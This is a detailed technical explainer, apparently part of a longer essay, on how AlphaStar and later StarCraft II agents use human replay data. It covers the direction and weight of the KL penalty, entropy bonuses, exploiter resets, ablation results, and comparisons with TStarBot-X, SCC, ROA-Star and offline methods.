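$$L(\theta)=\sum_k\left(c_k L_k^{\text{policy}}+b_k L_k^{\text{value}}\right)+\alpha\,D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{sup}})-\eta\,H(\pi_\theta).$$

The index $k$ runs over the win-loss reward and the pseudo-rewards for following $z$. For each reward, the policy loss makes actions that led to better results than forecast more probable, and the value loss improves the forecasts. $D$ is the KL divergence between the learner $\pi_\theta$ and the supervised policy $\pi_{\text{sup}}$, averaged over the recorded situations. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the learner's choices are more random. The coefficients $c_k$, $b_k$, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ weight the terms.

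While the KL penalty pulls the agent towards human play, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), part of the policy loss, encourages it to repeat the best parts of its own matches. For example, an agent might build a good army, raising its forecast reward from 0.1 to 0.4, but then attack badly and lose, for a reward of −1. If only the final result counted, building the army would be 1.1 worse than forecast. UPGO instead uses the forecast of 0.4 from just before the bad attack, so building the army counts as 0.3 better than forecast. In an experiment against fixed opponents, adding UPGO raised the agent's average win rate from 73% to 82%.

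In the text of the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues don't give the direction of the divergence or its weight $\alpha$. They also don't say whether the penalty applies equally to every part of an action, or whether choices of action type carry an extra penalty early in a match. They published their pseudocode and hyperparameters in separate supplementary files. Liu and colleagues, who based mini-AlphaStar on the paper and its pseudocode, list the same kinds of loss: an actor-critic loss, UPGO, the KL penalty and entropy. They don't give the direction or weight of the penalty in their paper either.

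### The two directions of the penalty

A single decision shows why the direction matters. Suppose the supervised policy gives three actions the probabilities $h=(0.90, 0.09, 0.01)$. The average reward is 0 for the first two actions and 1 for the third. An agent that only maximised reward would always choose the third action, while one that only imitated people would choose it 1% of the time.

The *learner-weighted* penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{human})$, averages over the learner's probabilities $p_a$. If $v_a$ is the average reward of action $a$, the learner should maximise

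$$\sum_a p_a v_a-\alpha\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{h_a}.$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to $p_a$ must be the same number $\mu$ for every action:

$$v_a-\alpha\ln\frac{p_a}{h_a}-\alpha=\mu.$$

Solving for $p_a$ gives

$$p_a=\frac{h_a\,e^{v_a/\alpha}}{\sum_b h_b\,e^{v_b/\alpha}}.$$

The learner multiplies each human probability by $e^{v_a/\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The multiplier for the third action is about 2.7 when the weight $\alpha$ is 1, and $e^5\approx148$ when it is 0.2.

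The *human-weighted* penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{learner})$, averages over the human probabilities instead. The part of it that depends on the learner is $-\sum_a h_a\ln p_a$, so the learner should maximise

$$\sum_a p_a v_a+\alpha\sum_a h_a\ln p_a.$$

Setting the derivatives equal again gives

$$v_a+\frac{\alpha h_a}{p_a}=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_a=\frac{\alpha h_a}{\mu-v_a}.$$

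The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines $\mu$. With a weight of 1, this gives $\mu^2-2\mu+0.99=0$, whose solutions are 0.9 and 1.1. The solution 0.9 would make the third action's probability negative, so $\mu=1.1$ and that probability is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10. With a weight of 0.2, $\mu\approx1.0025$ and the third action's probability is about 0.80.

| Penalty | Weight | First action | Second action | Third action |
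|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy, for comparison | – | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Learner-weighted | 1 | 0.885 | 0.088 | 0.027 |
| Learner-weighted | 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.036 | 0.600 |
| Human-weighted | 1 | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| Human-weighted | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 0.802 |

In this example, the human-weighted penalty allows more of the unusual action at both weights, so $\alpha$ doesn't describe the strength of the penalty unless the direction of the KL divergence is also known.

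#### Actions that people never take

The difference is greatest when an action's human probability is zero. The learner-weighted penalty is then infinite if the learner ever takes the action, so the learner can never adopt it, however well it works. The human-weighted penalty depends only on how much probability the learner takes away from human actions. If the third action in the example had a human probability of zero, the best policy under a human-weighted penalty with a weight of 0.2 would still choose it 80% of the time.

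A neural network normally gives every available action at least a small probability. Suppose the frozen policy gives the third action a probability of one in a million. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the learner's best probability for that action is about 0.00015 under the learner-weighted penalty, but stays close to 0.80 under the human-weighted penalty.

#### Actions that people do take

The human-weighted penalty preserves human behaviour, including mistakes, more strongly than the learner-weighted one, because it becomes infinite if the learner gives zero probability to an action that people take. Suppose people make a blunder with an average reward of −1 10% of the time, and otherwise make a choice with an average reward of 0. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the best policy still blunders 1.7% of the time under the human-weighted penalty, compared with 0.07% under the learner-weighted one.

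The same property can help bring back a strategy that the learner has almost stopped using. As in the earlier example of openings A and B, let a single parameter $x$ set the learner's probability $p$ of choosing a strategy, and let $h$ be the human probability. The two penalties change with $x$ at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dx}\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{learner})=p-h$$

and

$$\frac{d}{dx}\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{human})=p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{h}-\ln\frac{1-p}{1-h}\right].$$

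Suppose people choose the strategy 80% of the time, but the learner's probability has fallen to 0.1%. The rates are then −0.799 for the human-weighted penalty and −0.0083 for the learner-weighted one. Both penalties push the probability back up, but at equal weight the human-weighted one pushes nearly 100 times as hard. The factor $p(1-p)$ weakens the learner-weighted penalty when the strategy is rare. The reward signal contains the same factor, so neither the reward signal nor the learner-weighted penalty restores a lost strategy quickly.

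These calculations treat the value of each action as fixed, but in real matches that value changes as the agent and its opponents learn. The penalty can keep the agent from abandoning a strategy such as building aircraft, but the agent still has to learn from its matches how to make the strategy work.

### How the penalty differs from an entropy bonus

The entropy term in AlphaStar's loss acts as a bonus for randomness. For $n$ possible actions,

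$$H(p)=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a=\ln n-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

where "uniform" means choosing every action with equal probability. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising departures from random play.

In the three-action example, replacing the human penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The second action becomes more than twice as common as in human play, although it earns no more reward than the first. The bonus treats the first two actions alike because it contains no information about which one people prefer.

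Random exploration is especially inefficient when an action needs a location. AlphaStar chooses targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points, so a uniform choice has a 1 in 65,536 chance of picking any given point. A supervised policy gives more probability to the places where people build, move and attack.

The two terms can also work against each other. With a learner-weighted penalty, the policy that best balances reward, human play and entropy is

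$$p_a\propto h_a^{\alpha/(\alpha+\eta)}\,e^{v_a/(\alpha+\eta)}.$$

If the two weights are equal and all three actions are equally good, the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the human ones, which gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This is the same as sampling from the supervised policy at a temperature of 2. An action that people take 1% of the time becomes about seven times as common. If that action is a blunder, the entropy bonus can do considerable damage over a match with well over a thousand decisions, so its weight should usually be much smaller than the KL penalty's.

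### How the penalty differs from limits on an update

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also limit how much a policy can change at once. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, which discourages large departures from the policy that produced the latest training data. That comparison policy changes with each round of training, so these limits don't keep the agent near its starting point.

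Suppose the supervised policy attacks 20% of the time and each update raises the learner's probability of attacking by one percentage point. After 70 updates, the learner attacks 90% of the time. Each update changes the policy by less than 0.001 nats, but the final learner-weighted divergence from the supervised policy is 1.15 nats. A limit on the size of individual updates may allow all of them. The human penalty grows as the learner moves away from the supervised policy, because it is always measured from that fixed policy.

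AlphaStar's update rule has a related safeguard. According to David Choi of DeepMind, it mainly uses IMPALA, an algorithm that can learn from matches played by a slightly older version of the agent. The copies of AlphaStar that play matches receive new parameters from the learner every 10 seconds, and the learner uses each recording twice, so the current policy may differ from the one that chose an action.

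IMPALA corrects for this by multiplying each policy update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the older version played it. If the probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, the update counts half as much. If it has risen to 0.30, the ratio is 3, but a cap of 1 would stop the update from counting more than usual. The cap makes training more stable by limiting the influence of one old action, but it doesn't pull the policy back towards its older version.

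These ratios cause trouble when an action has many parts, because the ratio for the whole action is the product of the ratios for its parts. Three ratios of 0.5 give a product of 0.125, so the algorithm would learn little from that action. Vinyals and colleagues reduced this problem by updating the action type, the delay and the remaining arguments separately, which is an approximation because it treats the three as independent.

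### Policy distillation and Actor-Mimic

Vinyals and colleagues call the penalty a form of *distillation* towards an imitation policy. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the method for neural networks in general in 2015. The AlphaStar paper cites two later papers that applied it to game-playing agents: *Policy Distillation*, by Rusu and colleagues, and *Actor-Mimic*, by Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov.

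Researchers often use distillation to make a model smaller. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019) summarises the results of Rusu and colleagues on Atari games, where a student could play at the level of its teacher with a much smaller network. Rusu and colleagues also trained one student on several games, using a separate expert teacher for each. This student did better than both its teachers and a network that had learned all the games together by reinforcement learning.

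The teachers were networks that estimated the value of each available action. Yekun lists three ways for a student to learn from them:

- The student can predict only the teacher's best action. This discards useful information when several actions are almost equally good.
- It can predict the values themselves, but these have no fixed range and may be unstable, which makes them hard to learn.
- It can turn the values into probabilities at a chosen temperature and minimise the KL divergence between teacher and student.

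Suppose the teacher values three actions at 10, 9 and 0. At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. At a temperature of 5, they become 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. Either way, the student learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first and much better than the third. If it were trained only on the best action, it would learn that the other two are equally wrong.

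AlphaStar gets a similar benefit from using the supervised policy instead of individual recordings. A replay contains one action for each situation, while the supervised policy gives probabilities for all the alternatives, even in situations that appear in no replay.

*Actor-Mimic* likewise trained one network to imitate expert agents in several games, then used it to speed up learning in new games. Like AlphaStar, this method uses imitation to give reinforcement learning a better start. But the teachers in these experiments were experts at their games, while AlphaStar's supervised policy was far weaker than the agent it helped train. Matching such a teacher would have kept AlphaStar below 4,000 MMR. The penalty must therefore be weak enough for the reward to outweigh it when the agent finds a better way to play.

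Distillation usually averages over the teacher's probabilities, which corresponds to the human-weighted penalty. The citations therefore make that direction plausible for AlphaStar but don't confirm it, because researchers can use the general method with the divergence reversed.

The original AlphaGo also learned a policy from human games, but it used that policy during matches to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaStar does not search during a match, and the frozen policy influences its actions only through training.

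### Choosing the weight

If the penalty is too strong, the agent keeps imitating human play and loses matches that it has learned how to win. In the three-action example, a learner-weighted penalty with a weight of 10 raises the probability of the best action only from 1% to 1.1%.

If the penalty is too weak, the agent can drift away from human play before it has good evidence for doing so, because it estimates an action's value from a limited number of matches and luck affects the results. Suppose an action appears to be worth 0.1 more than the alternatives but is no better. If the error persists, a learner-weighted penalty with a weight of 0.1 lets the agent multiply the action's odds by $e\approx2.7$, while a weight of 0.01 lets it multiply them by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$.

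A weak penalty also lets the agent abandon strategies it may need later. In the three-action example with a weight of 0.05, the learner-weighted penalty leaves the first two actions with a combined probability of about 0.00002%. The human-weighted penalty leaves them with about 5%, which is enough for the agent to keep practising them occasionally.

The same weight can be too strong for some decisions and too weak for others. Under the learner-weighted penalty, an action with a human probability of 1% reaches a probability of 50% when

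$$\alpha=\frac{v}{\ln 99}\approx\frac{v}{4.6},$$

where $v$ is its advantage over the alternatives. With an advantage of 1, the weight can be as high as 0.22. An improvement of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning raises the average reward by only 0.05, so the weight would have to be 0.011 or less. An agent may therefore give up a bad human habit that often loses matches but keep many that cost it a little each time.

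Vinyals and colleagues compared agents with and without the penalty, but they did not publish a comparison of different penalty weights. The final agents were rated more than 2,000 MMR above the supervised policy, so the penalty did not keep them at that policy's level. The results don't show whether a different weight would have produced a stronger or more varied agent.

### Situations that people never reach

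The frozen policy is least reliable in situations that rarely occur in human games. It still produces action probabilities there, possibly very confident ones, by applying patterns it learned from other situations. The loss described in the paper contains no term for how familiar a situation is.

The KlaskTron policy described earlier repeatedly got stuck when its peg reached an area that human players had avoided. If researchers had used that policy as a frozen reference, a penalty for departing from it would have pulled a new agent towards the same ineffective movements. The new agent could have learned to escape only if the reward for doing so outweighed the penalty.

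A similar problem could arise in StarCraft as an agent becomes stronger. Suppose it learns to keep a damaged group of aircraft alive for much longer than human players usually do. The supervised policy was trained on few such positions and assigns a 99% probability to retreating, although attacking would win. The penalty discourages the attack as strongly as if thousands of experts had faced the position and retreated. League training makes such situations likely because exploiters search for play that the other agents cannot handle.

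Another difficulty is that the supervised policy is trained on replays from players of mixed ability and reproduces some of their mistakes, even in familiar situations. The penalty does not distinguish these mistakes from useful alternatives. Fine-tuning on wins by strong players reduces the problem at the start, but the policy is then frozen and is not updated to correct mistakes that reinforcement learning later exposes.

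### Returning exploiters to the supervised policy

AlphaStar also uses the supervised policy to restart its exploiters. After 4 billion training steps, or roughly 22 hours at about 50,000 steps per second, a main exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league and returns to the supervised parameters, even if it has not reached its target of a 70% win rate against the main agents.

A league exploiter has to beat every player in the league in more than 70% of games, and its time limit is 2 billion steps, or about 11 hours. It has a 25% chance of resetting after each copy it adds, so it resets once every four copies on average, but about 32% of the time it adds four copies in a row without resetting. This gives some league exploiters longer to develop a strategy.

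Resetting an exploiter helps the league find different weaknesses. If the exploiter kept training after the main agents had learned to counter its strategy, it might keep refining that same strategy. Restarting from the supervised policy gives it access to that policy's range of strategies, and it may develop a different one in the next run. The saved copy stays in the league, so the main agents must still be able to beat the old strategy.

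Resetting an exploiter to the supervised policy also removes its divergence from that policy at once, along with everything it has learned. The KL penalty gradually pulls an agent towards human play while letting it keep new skills.

The disadvantage of resetting is that the exploiter starts much weaker than the main agents it must beat. By the end of training, the main agents were rated on average about 2,350 MMR above the supervised policy. Under Blizzard's rating model, the weaker player would win fewer than one in 10,000 games. The model may not be accurate for such a large gap, but an exploiter that almost never wins has little to learn from.

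When a main exploiter had less than a 20% chance of beating a current main agent, Vinyals and colleagues gave it easier opponents in some of its matches. These were older versions of the main agents, chosen in proportion to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the exploiter's chance of winning. This value is 0.25 for an opponent the exploiter beats half the time and 0.0099 for one it beats in 1% of games, so the exploiter meets the evenly matched opponent about 25 times as often.

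This may not have been enough late in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that exploiters in their own version of AlphaStar gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. They suggest that finding a winning strategy through free exploration became too hard for exploiters starting from the supervised policy. Because their version was a re-implementation with less computing power, DeepMind's exploiters may not have declined in the same way.

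ROA-Star keeps the original exploiters and adds others that follow a fixed $z$ until the next reset. *Exploitative exploiters* receive a $z$ with which the main agent often wins, and always reset to the main agent's latest parameters, so they start with its current skill and can concentrate on improving one strong strategy. *Explorative exploiters* still reset to the supervised policy, but receive a $z$ that the main agent follows poorly.

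Huang and colleagues found that agents could easily exploit the usual edit-distance reward by building the common military units in $z$ and skipping the critical ones. For the explorative exploiters, they instead rewarded each correct item only until the first mistake and added a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the learner's probability of building the item that should have come next. If that probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats. The loss gives the exploiter a strong incentive to follow the human build order but applies only to production decisions, so the exploiter remains free to find its own way of controlling the army.

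## Measuring what each use of human data contributes

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much human data helped AlphaStar with an ablation, which adds or removes components to see how much each matters. They compared an agent without human data, the supervised policy, and three agents that used human data in progressively more ways during reinforcement learning. Once an agent had a human starting point, the KL penalty improved it more than the strategy summary $z$ did.

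### The experiment and its results

Vinyals and colleagues used a reduced version of the training, with one map (Kairos Junction) and only Protoss-versus-Protoss matches. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 10<sup>10</sup> steps. There were no exploiters, so the agents spent half their matches playing themselves and half playing their past versions, with more matches against the versions they found harder to beat.

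The researchers then rated each agent in 11,000 games against a fixed group of opponents. The group contained the 17 validation agents, which follow hand-picked strategies, and the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss.

| Agent | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 787 |
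| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the penalty and $z$ | 1,540 | 140 |

The first gain is the difference between two complete methods, since one agent learned only from matches and the other only from replays. The last three rows show what reinforcement learning added to imitation, a total of 604 points. The penalty accounts for 63% of that total, $z$ for 23%, and reinforcement learning without either for the remaining 14%.

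Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in individual matches should shift it by only a few points. Two training runs with the same settings could differ by more than that, but the paper gives only one rating per agent and no measure of variation between runs. The 84-point gain is therefore less certain than it would seem from the number of games.

### What the gains mean in win rates

Converting these gains into win rates requires a formula, and the one printed in the AlphaStar paper is unusual. It gives the chance that player 1 beats player 2 as

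$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)/400}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their ratings. Ordinary Elo has 10 in place of $e$, which makes the same gap count for much more.

Results against the elite bot provide a check on the base. The bot is rated 603, which is 333 points below the supervised policy. With base 10, that gap implies an 87% win rate for the policy, the same rate supervised agents achieved against this bot before fine-tuning. Base $e$ implies 70%. Mathieu and colleagues also used base 10 in their later study at the same laboratory. Base 10 is therefore more likely, although one match-up is not enough to be certain, and neither base fits if the agent in the ablation was fine-tuned, since fine-tuned agents won 96% of their games against the bot.

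| Component added | Gain | Expected win rate, base 10 | Expected win rate, base $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 84 | 62% | 55% |
| KL penalty | 380 | 90% | 72% |
| Statistic $z$ | 140 | 69% | 59% |

Each percentage is the predicted score of the agent with a component against the agent without it. On the ordinary Elo scale, the agent with the penalty should win nine out of ten games against the one without it. The choice of base changes the size of the effects but not their order.

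### Comparison with the league

The ablations suggest that human data were at least as important to AlphaStar's result as league training. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) presents league training as AlphaStar's way of balancing exploration against the use of what an agent already knows. Adding main exploiters to the best agent in the table raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The two kinds of exploiter added 284 points in total, compared with 520 for the KL penalty and $z$.

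The choice of opponents mattered about as much as the penalty. An agent trained against an even mixture of all its past versions, with no matches against its current self, had a rating of 1,143, which was 397 points below the agent with the usual mix of opponents. Both agents used human data. In these experiments, a strong agent needed human data, but an agent that used all of it could still learn poorly.

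### Why reinforcement learning without a penalty added so little

After 10<sup>10</sup> steps, the agent without a KL penalty was only slightly stronger than the policy it started from. It may have perfected a few strategies against itself and forgotten others, while the test group contained many different strategies. Losing several openings, for example, could have offset most of the rating it gained from fighting better. The KL penalty would slow this forgetting. But the researchers published only the agents' ratings, not their build orders or their distance from the supervised policy, so this explanation remains untested.

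In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) describe another problem that could have held the agent back. SCC, short for StarCraft Commander, is an agent that the Beijing company inspir.ai built along the same lines as AlphaStar. Its imitation phase trained a policy but no value function, so the value function's forecasts were close to random when reinforcement learning began. Suppose an untrained value function outputs 0.1 before the agent builds a worker and −0.5 afterwards. Training then discourages building workers, although nothing has gone wrong in the match.

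Wang and colleagues found that these noisy forecasts made training unstable, so they kept the policy fixed for the first 50 training steps and trained only the value function. The text of the AlphaStar paper mentions no such warm-up. If AlphaStar's forecasts were also poor at the start, the first updates may have damaged the human policy, and the penalty would have helped repair it. Some of the 380 points could then come from protecting the agent during its first hours of training, and a warm-up might have provided the same protection.

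Reinforcement learning may add more to imitation when the opponent is fixed. Opanowicz reports that all three of his reinforcement learning experiments improved significantly on his supervised agents. But he trained against built-in bots, which always play in a similar way, so an agent can forget most of its strategies and still beat them.

### How far the ablation supports this reading

#### The order of the components

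Vinyals and colleagues tested four of the eight possible combinations of the three components, adding the components in a single order. The penalty and $z$ both encourage human build orders, so whichever is added second has less left to improve.

Suppose an agent with a human start and $z$, but no penalty, had reached 1,250 Elo. Adding $z$ first would then have gained 230 points, and adding the penalty afterwards would have gained 290. The two components would look almost equally useful, even though the ratings of the first and last agents were unchanged. Nobody has published the rating of that middle agent.

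The test also doesn't show how much the starting parameters matter when there is a penalty. An agent that started with random parameters and a strong penalty would learn to imitate the supervised policy during reinforcement learning, because matching that policy's probabilities reduces the penalty. It might soon catch up with an agent that started from the supervised parameters. Without a penalty, the agent that started from the supervised parameters was rated 871 points above the agent without human data, but every agent in AlphaStar's league had the penalty.

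#### Human play or a stable reference

Part of the KL penalty's benefit might come from holding the agent near any sensible fixed policy. Han and colleagues at Tencent provide some evidence for this from TStarBot-X, their smaller version of AlphaStar. In the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a KL penalty that kept each agent close to a copy of itself saved about 12 hours earlier. The agents began to improve significantly faster, even though this reference was not a human policy.

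The comparison is weak because it sets the end of one run against its beginning, and the agents were already penalized separately for diverging from the supervised policy. It does show that slowing an agent's changes may be useful in itself. To measure how much of AlphaStar's gain came specifically from human play, researchers would need a third agent that is penalized for diverging from its own recent versions but not from human play.

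#### Penalty weight and training time

The rating of 1,400 was measured with one penalty weight, and the best weight may change during training. Early on, the supervised policy plays StarCraft better than an agent could learn to from the rewards of a few thousand matches. Later, the agent plays better than the supervised policy, so staying close to that policy is less useful.

The ablation also covered only about the first two days of training, roughly a twentieth of what each agent received in the full league. With more training, an agent without the penalty might rediscover what it had lost, and the gap would shrink. It might also settle into a narrow style and stop improving while the agent with the penalty continued to improve.

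#### Opponents descended from human data

All 57 test opponents started from a supervised policy and trained with human data. Because each agent trains by playing against itself, one that stays close to human play gets more practice against strategies like those in the test than one that has drifted away. The ratings may therefore favour human-like agents over equally skilled agents with an unfamiliar style.

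This matters especially for $z$, because the 17 validation agents, about 30% of the test group, each follow one human strategy. An agent trained with randomly sampled human strategies has practised playing and facing the same kinds of openings. But an unusual agent might surprise opponents that have only seen human-like play, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

DeepMind had good reason to test the agents against human-like opponents, since AlphaStar had to play against people. But the test can't show that human data produce the strongest possible StarCraft agent. It also can't show how the agents in the table would have ranked on Blizzard's server, where DeepMind tested only the supervised policy and agents from the full league.

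The bias is unlikely to explain the poor result of the agent trained without any human data, because that agent was also weaker than Blizzard's very easy bot. The comparison between the penalty and $z$ is less reliable, because it depends on the order of the steps, one penalty weight and this group of opponents.

### What other StarCraft II agents add

Other groups have since trained agents the same way with much less computing power, and their results show how much human data the method needs.

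| Agent | Races | Replays for imitation | Win rate against the elite bot after fine-tuning | KL penalty toward the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | All three | 971,000 | 96% | Yes |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 309,571 | 90% | Yes |
| SCC | Terran | 105,034 | 97% | Yes |

The win rates come from different match-ups and versions of the game, so they can't be used to rank the three agents. Both later groups kept the penalty, and the main text of *SCC* reports no run without it. Their success is consistent with AlphaStar's ablation but isn't a second measurement of what the penalty adds.

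#### Imitation from fewer replays

Wang and colleagues trained supervised policies on sets of 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, all by players above 4,300 MMR. With the same batch size, each policy's win rate against the elite bot peaked slightly above 70%. The policy trained on the smallest set soon got worse after its peak, probably because it was memorising individual games. The researchers credit their network's design, since earlier versions had played worse even with more data.

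The full set of replays became more useful with larger batches. Doubling the batch from 3,850 to 7,700 examples made the policy learn faster and reach a higher peak. The final policy was trained with batches of 15,400, then fine-tuned on 3,458 replays of wins by players above 5,500 MMR.

Another of their experiments bears on the suggestion that imitation works better with players of mixed ability, because their games contain more mistakes and recoveries. Wang and colleagues compared the set of 15,579 replays with a set of 17,173 by players above 5,300 MMR. The policy trained on the stronger players reached about 85%, some ten percentage points more than the other, so with sets of similar size, imitation worked better with stronger players.

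This fits with the result of Mathieu and colleagues, whose agent did worse when they kept only the best games. Their filtering also removed 98% of the recordings. The *SCC* result doesn't rule out some benefit from mistakes, since both of its replay sets came from good players and the test used a single bot.

Han and colleagues had 309,571 replays, but their first supervised policy won only 68% of its games against the elite bot. Common, uninformative actions dominated the training, so the team kept only a fifth of the "no operation" examples and a quarter of those for "Smart", a general command whose meaning depends on what the player clicks. They also gave more weight to rare abilities. An ability that occurred 50,000 times in the replays would count about 6.2 times as much as before, and the maximum multiplier was 10.

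This change raised the win rate to 85%, and fine-tuning on 1,500 stronger games brought it to 90%. The policy had learned from the same people in both cases. The amount of human data therefore poorly predicts how useful an imitation policy will be as a starting point or as the reference for the KL penalty.

#### Improvement beyond imitation

SCC's main agents finished more than 1,500 Elo above its supervised policy. The longest-trained one learned for 58 days at about 800 steps per second, or roughly 4 billion steps in total, which is fewer than the agents in AlphaStar's ablation. SCC also used a league with exploiters and several main agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

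The figure may also overstate the improvement. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratings from matches between consecutive versions of an agent and added up the differences. In a game with rock-paper-scissors strategies, each version can beat the one before it without improving as much against older opponents.

Blizzard's strongest cheating bot sees the whole map and gathers resources faster. On the map Triton, the supervised policy won 29% of its games against it when the bot played Terran, 10% when it played Protoss and 11% when it played Zerg. After reinforcement learning, in which the agent played only Terran against Terran, it won at least 99% of its games against each race.

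The agent could have forgotten how to play against the other two races. The KL penalty might have helped prevent this, but only indirectly, since the training program compared the two policies in situations from Terran games. General skills, such as running an economy and controlling an army, might also have been enough to beat the bot.

#### When human data were not enough

TStarBot-X shows that an agent can start from imitation of human play, be penalized for departing from it and be conditioned on $z$, yet still settle on a narrow range of strategies. In several attempts to follow AlphaStar's training method, Han and colleagues' main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. Their system consumed training data at only a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed.

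The researchers later added hand-written rules as another KL penalty. In a few critical situations, a rule specified the correct response, such as building Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and the loss grew as the agent's probabilities moved away from it. The researchers weighted the average in this divergence by the rule's probabilities, so the penalty strongly pushes the agent toward the recommended action when the agent has almost stopped choosing it. They used explicit rules because an agent needs an enormous number of matches to discover such facts from wins and losses.

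The finished TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. It combined human replays with hand-coded knowledge, so its results can't show what the replays alone would have achieved.

Wang and colleagues found $z$ particularly useful for training exploiters. With only the win-loss reward, their exploiters had great difficulty discovering the reaper rush, a fast Terran attack that people often use, and carrying it out well. Exploiters became much stronger when the researchers started them from the current main agent, which gave them skill learned through reinforcement learning, and rewarded them for following a suitable $z$, which gave them a useful plan from human data. The main agent then learned to defend against the attack.

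In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues also used replays to train part of the network to infer an opponent's hidden units, buildings and research from what the player could see. They trained this part during the supervised phase, then froze it and used its predictions throughout league training. Every 30 seconds, the agent received a reward if its scouting had made the predictions more accurate.

ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games against four professional players, who could look for weaknesses over repeated games. This shows that an agent with a human starting point can compete with professionals, who play far better than a policy that only imitates. The overall record doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because the agent also had new exploiters.

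### Drift and collapse without new matches

Mathieu and colleagues measured departures from human play more directly when they trained their offline actor-critic agent, which learned from recordings without playing new matches. The *critic* in this method is the value function that judges the recorded actions.

The researchers tried two critics. One kept learning to predict results for the agent's current policy, while the other predicted how human games end and stayed fixed. With either critic, the agent's win rate against the very hard bot rose at first. It then stayed high with the fixed critic but fell with the one that kept learning.

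To track the distance from human play, Mathieu and colleagues divided the agent's probability for each recorded action by the imitation policy's probability, and capped the ratio at 1. If $\mu$ is the human policy and $\pi$ is the agent's, the average ratio in a given situation is

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\right)=\sum_a \min\bigl(\mu(a),\pi(a)\bigr),$$

which is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities. Take people who expand 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. An agent that does each half the time has an overlap of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with them. If the agent attacks 90% of the time, the overlap falls to 0.3.

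The ratio fell faster and further with the critic that followed the agent, likely because of a feedback loop. If the critic overrates an unusual choice, the agent makes that choice more often, and the critic must then forecast results for a policy that the recordings tell it less about. Offline training includes no new matches in which the agent could try the choice, lose and correct the forecast.

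The fixed critic, trained on human games, avoids the loop because its forecasts don't depend on the new policy. It predicted the winner correctly at only 72% of steps, but that was enough to help. At a sampling temperature of 1, the actor-critic agent won 93% of its games against the bot, compared with 84% for imitation alone.

This experiment kept the value function tied to human games instead of using a KL penalty. It left the policy free to change, although training could alter only the type of action and the delay. The result supports the broader idea that a human reference can stop harmful drift, but we can't infer from it how much of AlphaStar's 380 points came from preventing drift, because AlphaStar kept playing matches and could discover that an overrated action was bad.

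#### Collapse with tree-search targets

Mathieu and colleagues saw a faster failure with MuZero Unplugged. Before each decision, this algorithm runs a tree search that samples some actions from the policy and uses a learned model of the game to estimate where they lead. In the full algorithm, training then shifts the policy toward the actions that the search rated highly, and the next search samples from the updated policy. In StarCraft II, the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose values the search had overestimated.

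Picking the best of many uncertain estimates produces this kind of error even when no single estimate is biased. Suppose a search compares 20 equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the estimate for the highest-rated action will be about 0.19 too high. If the policy learns to choose that action and the search repeats, the errors can build up.

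Searching once from the human policy improved play. Mathieu and colleagues then trained a new policy on the actions chosen by that search and searched again from there, still using the human value function. The second search played worse than the first and also worse than the new policy without any search. They think the search was trying actions outside the human data, where its estimates were too high. They kept the policy that imitates people and used search only during matches.

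Other offline methods also failed to improve on imitation. Deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favours the highest, was very unstable and won no games against the very hard bot. BCQ and CRR, which are designed to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, won 83% to 84%, about the same as imitation. Staying close to human play prevented a collapse in performance, but these agents still needed reliable estimates of which departures from it would help.

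## How human data shape behaviour in AlphaStar and in later agents

Human data made AlphaStar stronger and may also have affected how it plays. Its interface lets it select any group of its own units, wherever they are on the map, while a person has to set up groups in advance. It can also target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior", meaning what it had learned from replays.

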